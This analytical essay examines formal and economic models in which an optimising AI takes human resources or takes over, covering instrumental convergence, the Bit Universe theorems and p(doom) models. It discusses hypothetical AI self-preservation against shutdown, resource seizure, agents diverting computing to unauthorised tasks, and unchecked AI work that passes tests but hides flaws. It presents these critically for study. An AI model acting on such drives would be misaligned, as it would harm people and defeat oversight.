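# What simulations of AI systems that discard humans can and cannot show

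## What a simulated optimiser is and where its goal comes from

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI sometimes build formal models. They define a small world with resources, place an artificial agent in it, and work out by proof or by computer what the agent does. In several of these models, the agent ends up taking the resources that humans live on. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) concluded from their model that a powerful agent will not leave humans alone unless its goal attaches value to the state of the place where humans live.

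Critics have an obvious reply. Nobody told the agent to value humans, so of course it does not spare them, and the model has only handed back what the modeller put in. Call this the circularity charge. It has three steps:

1. The modeller writes a goal in which human welfare has no value of its own.
2. The modeller defines the agent as whatever carries out the plan that scores best by that goal.
3. Humans therefore keep their place only as long as keeping them is the best means to something else.

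The reasoning is valid. Whether it is also a criticism depends on what people use the model for, and we need some terms to work that out.

### A town's electricity

Suppose an AI system divides 100 units of electricity a day between a town's homes and an aluminium smelter staffed by the residents, and has only two plans to choose from. Under the first, the homes get 40 units and the smelter gets 60. With staff, the smelter makes a tonne of aluminium from each unit, so it produces 60 tonnes a day. Under the second, the homes get nothing, and the smelter gets all 100 units but has no staff. If an unstaffed smelter makes p tonnes from each unit, it produces 100p tonnes a day.

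An objective, or utility function, is the rule that scores outcomes for an agent. In the town it is tonnes of aluminium per day. The optimal plan is the one that no other available plan outscores, and a simulated optimiser is an agent that a modeller defines as taking the optimal plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do this in one line:

A := argmax U(s), over all feasible strategies s

Here U is the objective, and "argmax" means the strategy at which U is highest. If several strategies tie, the definition does not specify which one the agent takes. The calculation involves no psychology, so saying that such an agent "chooses" to cut off the homes means only that this plan had the highest U.

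If no machine can replace the workers, p is zero and the optimal plan keeps the homes lit, because that produces 60 tonnes and cutting them off produces none. If the machines improve enough that p passes 0.6, the optimal plan is to cut the homes off. Only the smelter has changed, since the objective is the same as before and the residents have done nothing different.

Aluminium has terminal value (also called final value) in this example, because the objective counts it for its own sake. Lit homes have instrumental value, meaning that they matter only because they help produce aluminium, and only while they do. The objective is indifferent to the residents, in the sense that its score for a given tonnage is the same whatever their condition. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define indifference to a region in the same way, as a utility function that is constant over every state the region could be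 in. A hostile objective, such as one that awarded points for dark homes, would be stranger, and the result does not require one.

A modeller could also include the residents in the objective. The score would then be tonnes of aluminium plus w times the units of electricity that reach the homes, where w is the welfare weight and zero means indifference. Keeping the homes lit now scores 60 + 40w. If the machines are as good as the workers (p = 1), cutting the homes off scores 100, so the optimiser keeps them lit only if w is greater than 1. With a weight of one half, the totals are 80 and 100, and the optimiser cuts the homes off even though the objective gives the residents some weight.

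Critics and modellers both tend to overlook that step three of the charge leaves room for humans to do tolerably well even when an AI gives their welfare zero weight. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) defines a misaligned AI as one that "assigns zero weight to human welfare" and asks when it would still deal with humans peacefully. Thompson's AI maximises paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It would gain more by stealing the zinc than by buying it, unless humans punished the theft, so it buys the zinc where they can credibly do so. Thompson then removes the humans' protections one at a time. An AI too strong to punish still takes less if humans can flee to a rival, and a patient AI with no rivals leaves people enough to keep producing. The worst outcome in his account occurs only when humans have no credible sanctions and no exit, and the AI ignores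 the future. Human welfare falls as the protections are removed, so the outcome depends on these conditions as well as on the zero weight.

Thompson in effect describes a town where p stays low. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already considered such agents and reached a darker conclusion. He accepts that an agent whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi might promote human welfare for as long as that is the best way to get more decimals. If it later expects to get more of them by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Thompson and Bostrom agree on how an indifferent optimiser behaves, but they disagree about how long human cooperation will remain useful to a system much more capable than people. Nobody can settle that from the system's objective, however carefully it is written.

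### Why the choice of goal may matter less than it seems

Aluminium is an arbitrary goal, but the allocator in the town would also score higher with 120 units than with 100 if its goal were glass or computing time for chess. This illustrates instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different terminal values tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Instrumental convergence is the standard answer to a sceptic who suspects that the modeller picked aluminium for effect.

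The idea goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in a conference talk that year, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a chess robot. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so by its own scoring it should resist being switched off. More space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, including chess, and a chess-playing goal includes nothing about whether getting them hurts anyone. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he restated each drive as a single "if" sentence. For example, if the goal is good chess and more resources make for better chess, the system should try to get more resources. These are conditional results, and they don't establish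 whether the "if" holds for any machine.

Bostrom named this claim the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its usual wording. He wrote that some instrumental values make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He also presented the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so nobody should count on an intelligent machine to conclude on its own that people matter. He cautioned that when several agents have similar power, strategic considerations complicate the reasons for acquiring resources in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

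In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) finds two claims in Bostrom's sentence. The first is that certain means would help with many goals, and the second is that many agents will in fact pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is milder. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal but suspects that it may have limited use for prediction.

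Thorstad distinguishes between what would help an agent and what the agent will pursue. The two cannot differ in a model with a simulated optimiser and a welfare weight of zero. The modeller defined the agent to take the plan that scores best on its objective, and the objective has no term for scruples that could count against the gain. So a model of this kind cannot be evidence that real systems will pursue whatever would help them, and on this point the circularity charge seems to me correct.

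### Two places a goal can come from

In a simulation, the optimiser's goal is a formula written by the modeller. Anyone can read the formula and check whether it has a term for human welfare. If it doesn't, that is because the modeller chose not to include one.

The language models behind current AI systems acquire their goals, if they have any, differently. Developers start with a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. This stage, called pretraining, leaves the network able to continue almost any kind of text, including text about what people value and why. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers have the system produce answers or attempt tasks, and they score the results by human judgement or automatic checks. They then adjust the numbers to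 make behaviour that earns a high score, or reward, more likely. The resulting network is disposed to act in some ways more than others, but it contains no explicit statement of its purpose.

*Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019) explains why the reward used in training should not be treated as the system's goal. Training uses the reward to adjust the system between actions. When the system acts, it has access to the results of those adjustments but not to the reward itself. Mikulik compares this to evolution, which selected humans for replication but produced people who care about families and legacies, most of whom do not try to donate sperm or eggs.

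He also gives a thought experiment. Developers train an agent to reach the exit door in a series of mazes, and the door always happens to be red. Then they test it in mazes with blue doors and other objects that are red. The agent might go to the blue door, blunder into walls, or travel competently to the red objects. The training reward would be the same in all three cases, because going to doors and going to red things earned the same reward. The agent's learned goal is what it tends to bring about, and the reward alone does not determine it. Experimenters have since seen something similar in small trained agents, such as one that learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests. Likewise, if every power cut in the town brought angry phone calls, an allocator rewarded for preventing cuts might have learned to prevent the calls.

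Where a system's goal comes from matters when applying results from models to real systems. Bostrom listed three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would pursue. We can rely on knowing what its designers built in, on its having inherited motives from a human template such as a scanned brain, or on convergent instrumental reasons. Pretraining on human text fits neither of the first two well, because nobody builds the values in and learning from what people have written is at best a loose form of inheritance. That leaves convergent instrumental reasons, which are the basis of the formal models but are the least informative about any particular system.

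### Three questions that the debate runs together

Much of the quarrel over these models comes from treating three questions as one:

1. What would an agent with a given objective do?
2. Which objectives will real AI systems have?
3. Do real AI systems have anything like an objective at all?

A model with a hand-written objective can only show what follows mathematically from that objective. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy "Bit Universe", for instance, shows what an optimal plan does to a region with a weight of zero. Setting the weight to zero by hand is not a flaw, because the model is meant to show what follows from that choice. It is a mistake, however, to present the result as a forecast. Critics can also go wrong if they assume that training will produce a larger weight just because a modeller chose the zero.

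The objectives of real systems will depend on training, and there is substantial disagreement about what those objectives will be. In 2012, Bostrom thought it "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare, which is a natural view if programmers must write the goal out by hand. Thorstad objects that we cannot assume future systems will need to be given their goals in such a primitive form. He expects some misalignment, but notes that even a system that slightly overrated green tea would count as misaligned. The argument for catastrophe depends on systems caring far too little about human disempowerment, and he finds no existing example of a goal going wrong in training that comes close to this.

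He also ran a small test, asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence against the idea that a machine would be too literal-minded to understand the instruction, but weak evidence about what a powerful system would do, because a system can describe a value accurately without acting on it, and training rewards good descriptions.

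Omohundro thought that capable real systems would end up with objectives whatever their original design. In the talk, he argued that inconsistent preferences leave a system open to exploitation. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its resources, and rivals can profit from such a flaw. A system able to rewrite itself would therefore remove its inconsistencies until it behaved as if it were maximising a utility function. Bostrom, who otherwise sided with Omohundro, was less convinced by a related argument about inconsistent beliefs, which clever bookmakers could exploit. He noted that an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker may lose little by leaving some of its inconsistencies alone.

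Mikulik points out that heavy optimisation can produce something that doesn't itself optimise anything, such as a bottle cap. He regards it as a hard question whether trained systems resemble bottle caps or people, but guesses that highly capable ones will be goal-directed. He adds that a competent system can be worrying even if its actions aren't strictly optimal. Eric Drexler, an engineer and writer on advanced technology, doubts that very capable AI has to be an agent. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) report in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that he thinks a research process run more and more by specialised AI tools could become superhuman without containing any goal-pursuing agent. They also report the usual worry that a tool becomes more useful the more people let it act by itself, so competing organisations may build agents anyway.

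If real systems turn out to have nothing like an objective, most results about simulated optimisers will not apply to them, but humans would not necessarily be safe. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) present a model in which no AI system reasons about human welfare or picks a best plan. Lines of AI systems copy themselves, some spend part of their resources on serving humans, and whichever behaviour brings the most long-run growth becomes common. Serving humans can help a line grow, because people may restore helpful systems after a breakdown. If AI systems learn to recover without human help, that advantage can vanish, and under some conditions the human population falls to zero. Step two of the circularity charge does not apply to this model, so a critic would have to challenge another assumption, such as the stipulation that AI activity directed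 at its own replication harms people.

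## Resource models whose objective is written by hand

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their model to answer people who thought that a powerful AI would have no reason to trouble humanity. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that such a system would leave people alone. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, two writers on AI, expected it to behave ethically because it would benefit from cooperation and trade. Testing these claims requires a model universe in which an agent can either take resources from a place to use elsewhere or leave that place alone.

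### Regions, resources and a score that adds up

The model universe has n regions, which we can picture as planets. Region i is in some state, written s_i. At each time step the agent picks an action a_i for every region, and a fixed rule T_i gives the region's next state:

next s_i = T_i(a_i, s_i)

What the agent does in one region therefore affects other regions only through its resources. At each step it divides its resources among the regions, possibly holding some back, and what it puts into a region determines which actions it can take there. Another rule sets which resources it gets back, and these may be fewer or more than it put in. The term "resource" is broad, and includes a machine if owning it makes new actions possible. A modeller can represent space travel by making every action on a distant planet useless until the agent has the resources to get there.

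A strategy is a full list of actions and allocations, ending when the agent halts everywhere. The agent takes the strategy with the highest utility, and utility depends only on the state in which the universe ends up:

U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

Because the score is a sum, a modeller can set the value of each region separately. If humans live in region h and U_h is constant, the agent is indifferent to what happens in h and acts there only to raise the value of other regions. The value of one region cannot depend on the state of another, and how people fared along the way affects the score only if the final state bears some trace of it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that real physics has no such clean borders between regions. They use the borders to describe an agent that values one region for itself and another only for what it yields.

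### Cheap lunches

The theorems concern what the agent extracts from a region. An action is null if it returns at most what the agent put in, and non-null if it returns something new. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that never loses resources and at some point gains some. The agent may need resources to start it, but it gets them back. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

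Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer solar panels as an illustration, because panels take energy to make and return it later. But their definition requires every single action to return at least what went into it, so strictly, a panel that took a year to return the energy used to make it would not qualify.

Suppose that an optimal strategy takes nothing from region i, that the agent is indifferent to i, and that unused resources would cover a cheap lunch there. Adding the lunch takes nothing away from the other regions, and what happens in region i does not affect the score, so the new strategy scores the same as the old one. This gives Theorem 1, which states that at least one optimal strategy takes something from region i. The result is weak because an agent that left the region alone would be just as optimal.

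Theorem 2 strengthens the conclusion from "may" to "must", and it needs a stronger premise. Let u be the best score the agent can get from all the other regions without drawing on region i. Suppose there is a plan b for those other regions with U(b) > u, and that a cheap lunch in region i would supply the extra resources b requires without tying up anything b needs. If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy takes something from it.

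The proof is short:

1. Take any strategy that extracts nothing new from region i. Outside i it scores at most u, because u is by definition the best available without help from i.
2. Inside i it scores some constant k, the same k as every other strategy, because the agent is indifferent to the region. Its total is at most u + k.
3. Eating the lunch and carrying out plan b scores U(b) + k, which is more. So no strategy that extracts nothing from region i is optimal.

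Theorem 3 drops the indifference. Let Δu_i be the most that region i can matter, meaning the gap between the agent's score for the best state of the region and its score for the worst. If

U(b) > u + Δu_i

then again every optimal strategy takes something from region i. The reasoning runs through the worst case. Even if extraction leaves the region in the state that the agent likes least, and abstaining would have left it in the state that the agent likes most, the gain elsewhere is bigger than the loss. Indifference is just the case Δu_i = 0.

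But an agent can take something new from a region without harming it. In the example of the town and its smelter, an allocator that keeps the homes lit in order to have workers also gets something from the residents. In the regional model, hiring them and stripping their houses for copper could both be non-null actions, so the theorems cover an agent that trades as well as one that plunders. Whether it trades or plunders depends on the yields, which the modeller has to supply separately from the objective.

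Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this. In their model, the agent trades with humans as long as trade brings in more resources than force would. They think Waser's expectation is reasonable for a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but that a far more powerful one would have better options, such as covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories. This judgement about technology may well be right, but no theorem in the paper bears on it. Thompson starts from an equally indifferent objective but, unlike them, gets trade and taxation rather than plunder, because he assumes people remain worth dealing with.

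Their reply to Tipler has the same mixed character. They argue that the existence of more energy elsewhere doesn't protect Earth, because an indifferent agent can collect both. The optimist therefore has to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. They find that implausible, and cite estimates that each square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day and that the living matter on an average square metre stores about 100 million joules more. These figures are evidence that Earth has a lot of energy to take. They don't establish that the agent would have any use for it, and on that point Tipler has a stronger case than they allow, as their own toy example can show.

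### The Bit Universe

The Bit Universe is a toy model in which each region is a row of positions, each holding a 0, a 1 or an X. Zeros and ones represent ordered matter, and X represents disordered matter. At each step, the agent may burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. Burning requires no energy to start, so the whole unit is a net gain. The agent may also use one unit of energy in a region to flip a bit there from 0 to 1 or back. The objective is the number of 1s in each region multiplied by that region's weight, summed over all regions.

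In a small example that follows these rules, region a has four 0s and a weight of 1. Region h, where the humans live, has four 1s and a weight of w. The agent starts with no energy.

| What the agent does to region h | Region h at the end | Region a at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 1 1 1 1 | X X 1 1 | 2 + 4w |
| Burns half of it | X X 1 1 | X 1 1 1 | 3 + 2w |
| Burns all of it | X X X X | 1 1 1 1 | 4 |

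Without fuel from h, the agent can turn only half of region a into 1s, because it has to burn one 0 to flip another. Two units of energy from h let it keep a 0 it would otherwise burn and flip that 0 to a 1. Burning two human bits therefore lowers the score by 2w and raises it by 1 for the extra 1 in region a, a net gain whenever w is below 0.5. The same is true of the second pair of bits, so the agent burns all of h when w is below 0.5 and none of it when w is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all three plans score 4.

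Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. Without region h's fuel, the best score outside h is u = 2. The better plan has U(b) = 4, and region h can change the score by at most Δu_h = 4w. The condition 4 > 2 + 4w holds exactly when w < 0.5.

As in the town, a small positive weight is not enough. An agent that values a human bit at 0.4 of one of its own still burns every human bit. The 0.5 figure is specific to this layout, since it reflects the rate at which fuel converts into finished 1s.

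We can add Tipler's abundance to the model with a lifeless moon, a third region with four bits that the objective does not count. The agent burns the moon and uses the energy to set all of region a to 1, which leaves nothing to improve there. Leaving h alone now scores 4 + 4w and burning it scores 4, so any positive weight is enough to make the agent leave h alone. Since u has risen to 4 and no plan b can beat it, Theorem 2 no longer applies and only Theorem 1 does. At w = 0 both choices score 4, so the agent might or might not burn h.

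But suppose region a is bigger and starts with twelve 0s. The moon's fuel then gets the agent to eight 1s, and the fuel from h would get it to ten. Since 10 > 8 + 4w when w is below 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 again. Tipler's argument works for an objective that the agent can finish, but not for one that can always use more resources. In their proof about an indifferent agent, Benson-Tilsen and Soares rule out the case where the moon's fuel is enough, because they assume that the agent values every region except h and that enough 0s remain elsewhere to use up the fuel.

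An agent that values the human region highly may still change it in ways its inhabitants don't want. Suppose region h starts at 1, 0, 1, 0, region a is as in the table, and w = 3. If the agent leaves h alone, it scores 2 + 2w, which is 8. If it instead burns three of the four 0s in region a, uses two units of the energy to flip the 0s in h, and uses the third to flip the last 0 in a, region h ends at 1, 1, 1, 1 and the total is 13. This erases the alternating pattern in h, which the inhabitants may have been attached to. The agent erases it because its objective puts a high value on 1s in the region where people live, whether or not people want them there.

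Other weights give the inhabitants of this version no better luck:

- If w is below 0.5, the agent burns the whole region, for a score of 4.
- If w is between 0.5 and 1, it burns the two 0s and keeps the two 1s, for a score of 3 + 2w.
- If w is above 1, it rewrites everything to 1s, for a score of 4w + 1.

Burning the two 0s always scores one point more than leaving the region alone, so the agent never leaves it alone at any weight. Theorem 3 guarantees extraction only below a weight of 0.5, but in this example extraction continues up to 1. Above 1, the agent extracts nothing from region h, and all its actions there count as "null" in the theorems' vocabulary, even though they alter half the region.

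Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, whatever the agent values, "it does not leave region h alone". The version with four 1s is an exception. Any weight above 0.5 leaves the region unchanged, because its inhabitants already live in the one arrangement that scores highest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would presumably reply that nobody should count on this coincidence, since human preferences are complicated and the agent's objective takes no account of them. That seems fair as a description of the toy model, where the modeller has made the agent value only 1s. But a row of bits can't show how often a real objective would conflict with human preferences in this way.

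The paper acknowledges two further simplifications. First, its agent always finds the best strategy, which makes it more or less omniscient, whereas real systems have to rely on rules of thumb. The paper argues that a system approximating such an agent would also strip a region of its resources "if it could figure out how to do so", but adds that the model is unsuited to working out when a limited agent would start to. Second, the agent stands outside its universe, so a modeller can represent switching it off only by an artificial device, such as a rule that the agent's actions have no effect once some region enters a certain state. So although the paper defends Omohundro's "drives", its theorems support his claim about resources much more directly than his claim about survival.

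### An economy in which one good replaces another

Economists have written larger-scale models with the same structure. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) start from transformative AI, meaning AI that lets machines perform every economically valuable task better than people can. They then suppose that this AI takes over, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere.

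Output in their model requires hardware, which does the physical work, and software, which contains the instructions. Human brains and digital programs both supply instructions, and after full automation they are substitutes:

Y = F(αK, A(hN + ψχK))

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and computers, N is the human population and A is the level of technology. The term hN is human brainpower and ψχK is its digital counterpart; the remaining letters are conversion rates. Machines can multiply much faster than people, and as K grows relative to N, the human term becomes negligible and output becomes roughly proportional to K. Growiec and Prettner therefore assume the economy grows at 5 to 40 per cent a year after a takeover, compared with 1.75 per cent without one.

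In the good scenario, which they call cornucopia, the AI decides how much of the output humans consume at each moment and how much to reinvest. It solves

maximise ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) dt, subject to dK/dt = Y − C − δK

Here C is human consumption, u is the utility people get from it, ρ is the rate at which the future is discounted, and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. This is the problem that a benevolent human planner would solve. M(t), the probability that humanity is still alive at time t, is set to 1 for all time. This also requires the AI to be corrigible, meaning that its goal can still be corrected as new facts come in.

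The bad scenario that concerns us is their "Failure Mode #1", in which the AI does not care about humans:

maximise ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C†(t)) dt, subject to dK/dt = Y − C† − δK

C† is some other good that people neither need nor want, such as paperclips. M(t) is now 0 from the moment of takeover, and humanity's expected remaining lifespan is zero. The production function, discounting and utility curve are the same as before, so replacing C with C† is enough to change the outcome from permanent abundance to extinction.

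In the Bit Universe, the agent could spare the humans, but the plan that did so scored lower. In Failure Mode 1, human consumption (C) drops out of both the budget and the goal, so the AI never chooses whether to feed anyone. Growiec and Prettner add in words that the AI diverts energy and materials to paperclips, and that people die without life-sustaining goods.

We can restore the choice by writing the budget as dK/dt = Y − C − C† − δK. Output given to humans is then unavailable for paperclips or new machines, and it produces nothing in return. The best C is zero, so the paper's verbal argument holds up, but it depends on two assumptions. Replacing C with C† in the objective removes the terminal value of human consumption, and dropping hN from production removes its instrumental value. If human brainpower still mattered to output, the paperclip maximiser would have a reason to keep some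 people fed, as the rulers in Thompson's account do.

Neither scenario derives survival from the economics either. The paper sets M = 1 for one goal and M = 0 for the other. Even in the paper's own story, people with full granaries would survive for a while after the takeover, so setting M to zero at time zero is a simplification and shouldn't be read as a prediction about timing. This matters little for the paper's purpose, which is to compare the welfare of whole futures. Its other failure modes include objectives that leave out only part of what humans need and objectives that also count something lethal.

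### Where the probability of misalignment comes from

The model does not produce the chance that an AI ends up with the dagger. That enters as a separate number, p3, in a formula for the overall probability of catastrophe:

p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

The inputs are the probabilities that transformative AI arrives within some period (p1), that it takes over if it arrives (p2), that its goal is misaligned if it takes over (p3), and that an AI whose goal is right at first turns out not to be corrigible (p4). Setting all four to 0.5, for example, gives 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19 per cent.

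Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four inputs, so they chose values that reproduce various well-known people's overall estimates of the probability of doom. Their values for p3 range from 0.01, in a scenario matched to the AI scientist Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 per cent, to 1, in one matched to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of over 95 per cent. They describe these values as numerical illustrations only and ask readers not to attribute them to the people named.

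The caution is necessary because one known total cannot determine four unknowns. Three of the paper's scenarios put the chance of doom at between 15 and 20 per cent, with p3 at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. In the last of these, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of taking power and, if it does, a 90 per cent chance of starting with the right goal. The paper gives reasons for thinking alignment is hard, including the orthogonality thesis and the difficulty of stating human values precisely. Anyone disputing the size of p3 has to engage with these arguments, which come from the literature, because the equations for the two scenarios would be the same whether p3 were one in a million or nine in ten.

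They also calculate a quite different value of p3, and readers could easily mistake it for an estimate. Suppose that a benevolent planner must choose between a world without a takeover, with total welfare W_0, and a gamble that yields cornucopia, with welfare W_A, or immediate extinction, which scores zero. The planner is indifferent when

W_0 = (1 − p3)·W_A, or p3 = 1 − W_0/W_A

This is the largest chance of misalignment that the planner would tolerate. With future welfare discounted at 3 per cent a year and an AI economy growing at 30 per cent, it depends enormously on risk aversion, which they write as θ. At θ = 1 the planner would accept a 45 per cent chance of extinction. At θ = 1.5 the limit is 0.28 per cent, and at θ = 2 it is about 0.001 per cent. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028 per cent, but their table has 0.0028 as a probability, which is a hundred times as much.)

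The tolerated risk falls sharply between θ = 1 and θ = 1.5 because, above θ = 1, utility has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. A tolerance of 0.28 per cent means that the slow-growing world already provides 99.72 per cent of the welfare of cornucopia, so the planner has little to gain by gambling. The paper concludes that even a small risk of doom would justify large spending on AI safety. That follows if the true risk is above the planner's limit, which is a modest requirement for anyone who accepts θ = 1.5. The conclusion depends on the paperclip maximiser's behaviour only through the assumption that everyone dies.

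In the model in Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it from the owners' intended work to an unauthorised task. Pinter assumes that human and AI objectives conflict, and that diversion raises the risk of a loss that falls on all humans. The amount diverted is a result of the model and depends on prices. As the agents divert more, useful computing becomes scarcer and its return in production rises, which discourages further diversion. The shared risk weakens this check, because a disaster would reduce the return to production by more than it would reduce the agents' reward from diversion. Under some conditions, the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

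Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values of his parameters. Their central answers imply a single outcome with relatively little diversion, "for now". He offers this only as a sense of scale. The answers are estimates of how far AI agents would stray, not measurements, and they come from the kind of system Pinter is modeling.

### Weights that do not steer the AI

The models discussed so far all give the AI a hand-written objective, but the evolving AI lineages of Lo and Zhao have none. Their closest equivalent to a welfare weight is f, the probability that an AI instance serves humans instead of copying itself. Selection, rather than the modellers, determines which value of f becomes common.

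Two of their results have no parallel in the Bit Universe. Selection can favour a positive f that is still too small to keep humanity from declining. And if AI lineages cannot recover from breakdowns without human help, the human population never falls to zero, because as humanity shrinks it repairs fewer machines, which reduces their harmful influence. An optimiser that foresaw this would keep its repairers alive on purpose, but in this model the protection requires no foresight. It holds only under the model's assumptions and only while AI lineages depend on human repair.

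A number that looks very much like a welfare weight can also belong to somebody other than the AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe an economy where firms deploy more AI labour than people can check. Some of the unchecked work serves a measurable target and fails the purpose behind it, like software that passes every test and contains a hidden flaw. They write the volume of such work as

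X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)·L_a

L_a is the total amount of AI labour, s_v is the share that people can verify, and τ is how closely the AI agents follow human intent, from 0 to 1. If there are 100 units of AI labour, people can verify 60 per cent of it and τ is 0.75, then X_A is 10 units. This work uses real resources, so it competes with human consumption and with investment for the same output. If it grows faster than productivity, the economy can look prosperous while less and less of what it produces is useful to people.

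To judge such a path, Catalini and colleagues use a welfare function with one adjustable parameter, λ:

W = ∫ e^(−rt) [U(C_Y) + λ·V(X_A)] dt

C_Y is human consumption, r discounts the future, and V is the value of what the AI agents consume. When λ is 0, the agents are tools and X_A is waste, so a path on which X_A crowds out human consumption is a catastrophe. When λ is 1, the agents are humanity's successors, and if V is high enough, the same path can count as a good outcome even if human consumption falls to zero.

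In the Bit Universe, raising w from 0.4 to 0.6 saves the human region because the agent maximises the formula that contains w. The agents in this economy do not maximise W, so moving λ from 0 to 1 changes only how an evaluator judges the path. Every quantity on the path, including how much food people have, stays the same.

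## Which part of the result is assumed and which part is found

People often summarise these models by saying that the AI discards humans once they have "outlived their usefulness". Three numbers are enough to work out when that happens and to separate the modeller's assumptions from the model's results.

### The keep-or-drop rule

Suppose an agent controls some resource, such as electricity or farmland, and has to decide where one unit of it goes. The unit can support people, or the agent can use it for something else. All three numbers are in the points of the agent's own objective:

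- b is what people produce for the agent if they get the unit.
- w is the welfare weight, here the points that the objective awards for the welfare the unit supports.
- r is the return from using the unit elsewhere.

Giving the unit to people scores b + w, and using it elsewhere scores r. A simulated optimiser takes the higher score, so it keeps the people when

b + w > r

and drops them when r is larger. If b is 2 and w is 0, it drops them once r passes 2. If w is 4, it drops them once r passes 6.

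Suppose r is 5 and the weight w is 4. People have then outlived their usefulness, since they produce 2 points from a unit that could earn 5, but the agent keeps them because 2 + 4 is more than 5. A loss of usefulness therefore leads the agent to drop people only if w is smaller than the gap, which is 3 here. If w is zero, the agent drops people whenever they produce less than the unit could otherwise earn.

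The modeller chose w, and the model computes the crossing point, the value of r at which the decision flips. In this bare version the computation is a single addition, so a critic can fairly say that it yields nothing new.

The crossing point is less obvious when b and r both depend on something else. In the town with the smelter, 40 units of electricity keep the homes lit, and the residents raise the smelter's output on the other 60 units from the p tonnes a unit that the machines make alone to one tonne. Each unit sent to the homes therefore adds b = 1.5(1 − p) tonnes, while the same unit sent to the smelter would make r = p tonnes. Better machines raise r and lower b, and with no weight on welfare the two are equal at p = 0.6. Someone who watched only r, and left b at its starting value of 1.5, would think the residents safe until the machines alone could make 1.5 tonnes a unit.

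The rule also shows how long a weight protects people. If r starts at 1 and grows by 10 per cent a year, it passes 2 after about seven years and 6 after about nineteen. A weight of 4, twice the value of everything people produce, therefore delays the outcome by less than twelve years. But if r levels off at 5, the same weight protects people for good. Setting w = 4 does not determine whether the weight prevents the outcome or only postpones it, because that also depends on whether r has a ceiling.

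### Thorstad's five challenges

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, gives the circularity charge its most careful form. He asks whether the theorems support the claim that arguments for catastrophe need, which is that many intelligent agents would pursue some value so far that humanity permanently loses its power. He thinks they don't, and raises five challenges:

- Premise shifting means proving a nearby claim in place of the one the argument needs. A theorem might show that an agent gains something by taking resources, for example, and leave open whether it would take enough to disempower anyone.
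- The wise fool problem concerns agents that are clever enough to overpower humanity against active opposition, although the modeller has given them minds too simple to represent a reason for not doing it.
- Designer neutrality means assuming almost nothing about the people who build the system. Thorstad wants to know what will happen given the choices that designers will make, and a neutral theorem covers only what might happen if they used no judgement.
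- Threat durability is the requirement that a danger should survive the obvious technical fixes.
- Amorality is a limit on scope. If the modelled agents lack moral understanding or moral motivation, the results apply only to agents with the same deficits.

Amorality is the closest of these to the circularity charge. Thorstad grants that the regional model's results about indifferent agents are plausible, but he finds them unsurprising. As an example, he writes that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. Predicting such behavior doesn't require a theorem, and the argument from power-seeking was supposed to cover agents that do care about humanity.

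Thorstad separates understanding from motivation. Existing AI systems already reproduce many human moral judgements, so a modeller cannot assume that a far more capable system would fail to see what is wrong with disempowering everyone. The system might see this and not be moved by it, but the modeller has to argue for that. Showing that the system's morals are imperfect would not be enough either, since Thorstad says the same of his own. The modeller would have to show that its moral flaws are serious enough to lead to catastrophe.

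All of this seems right about w, but the coffee comparison leaves out b and r, which the model is meant to study. People are indifferent to coffee plants too, yet they tend huge numbers of them because the plants are worth more to them alive. Knowing that an agent is indifferent to something therefore doesn't tell us whether it will farm it or destroy it.

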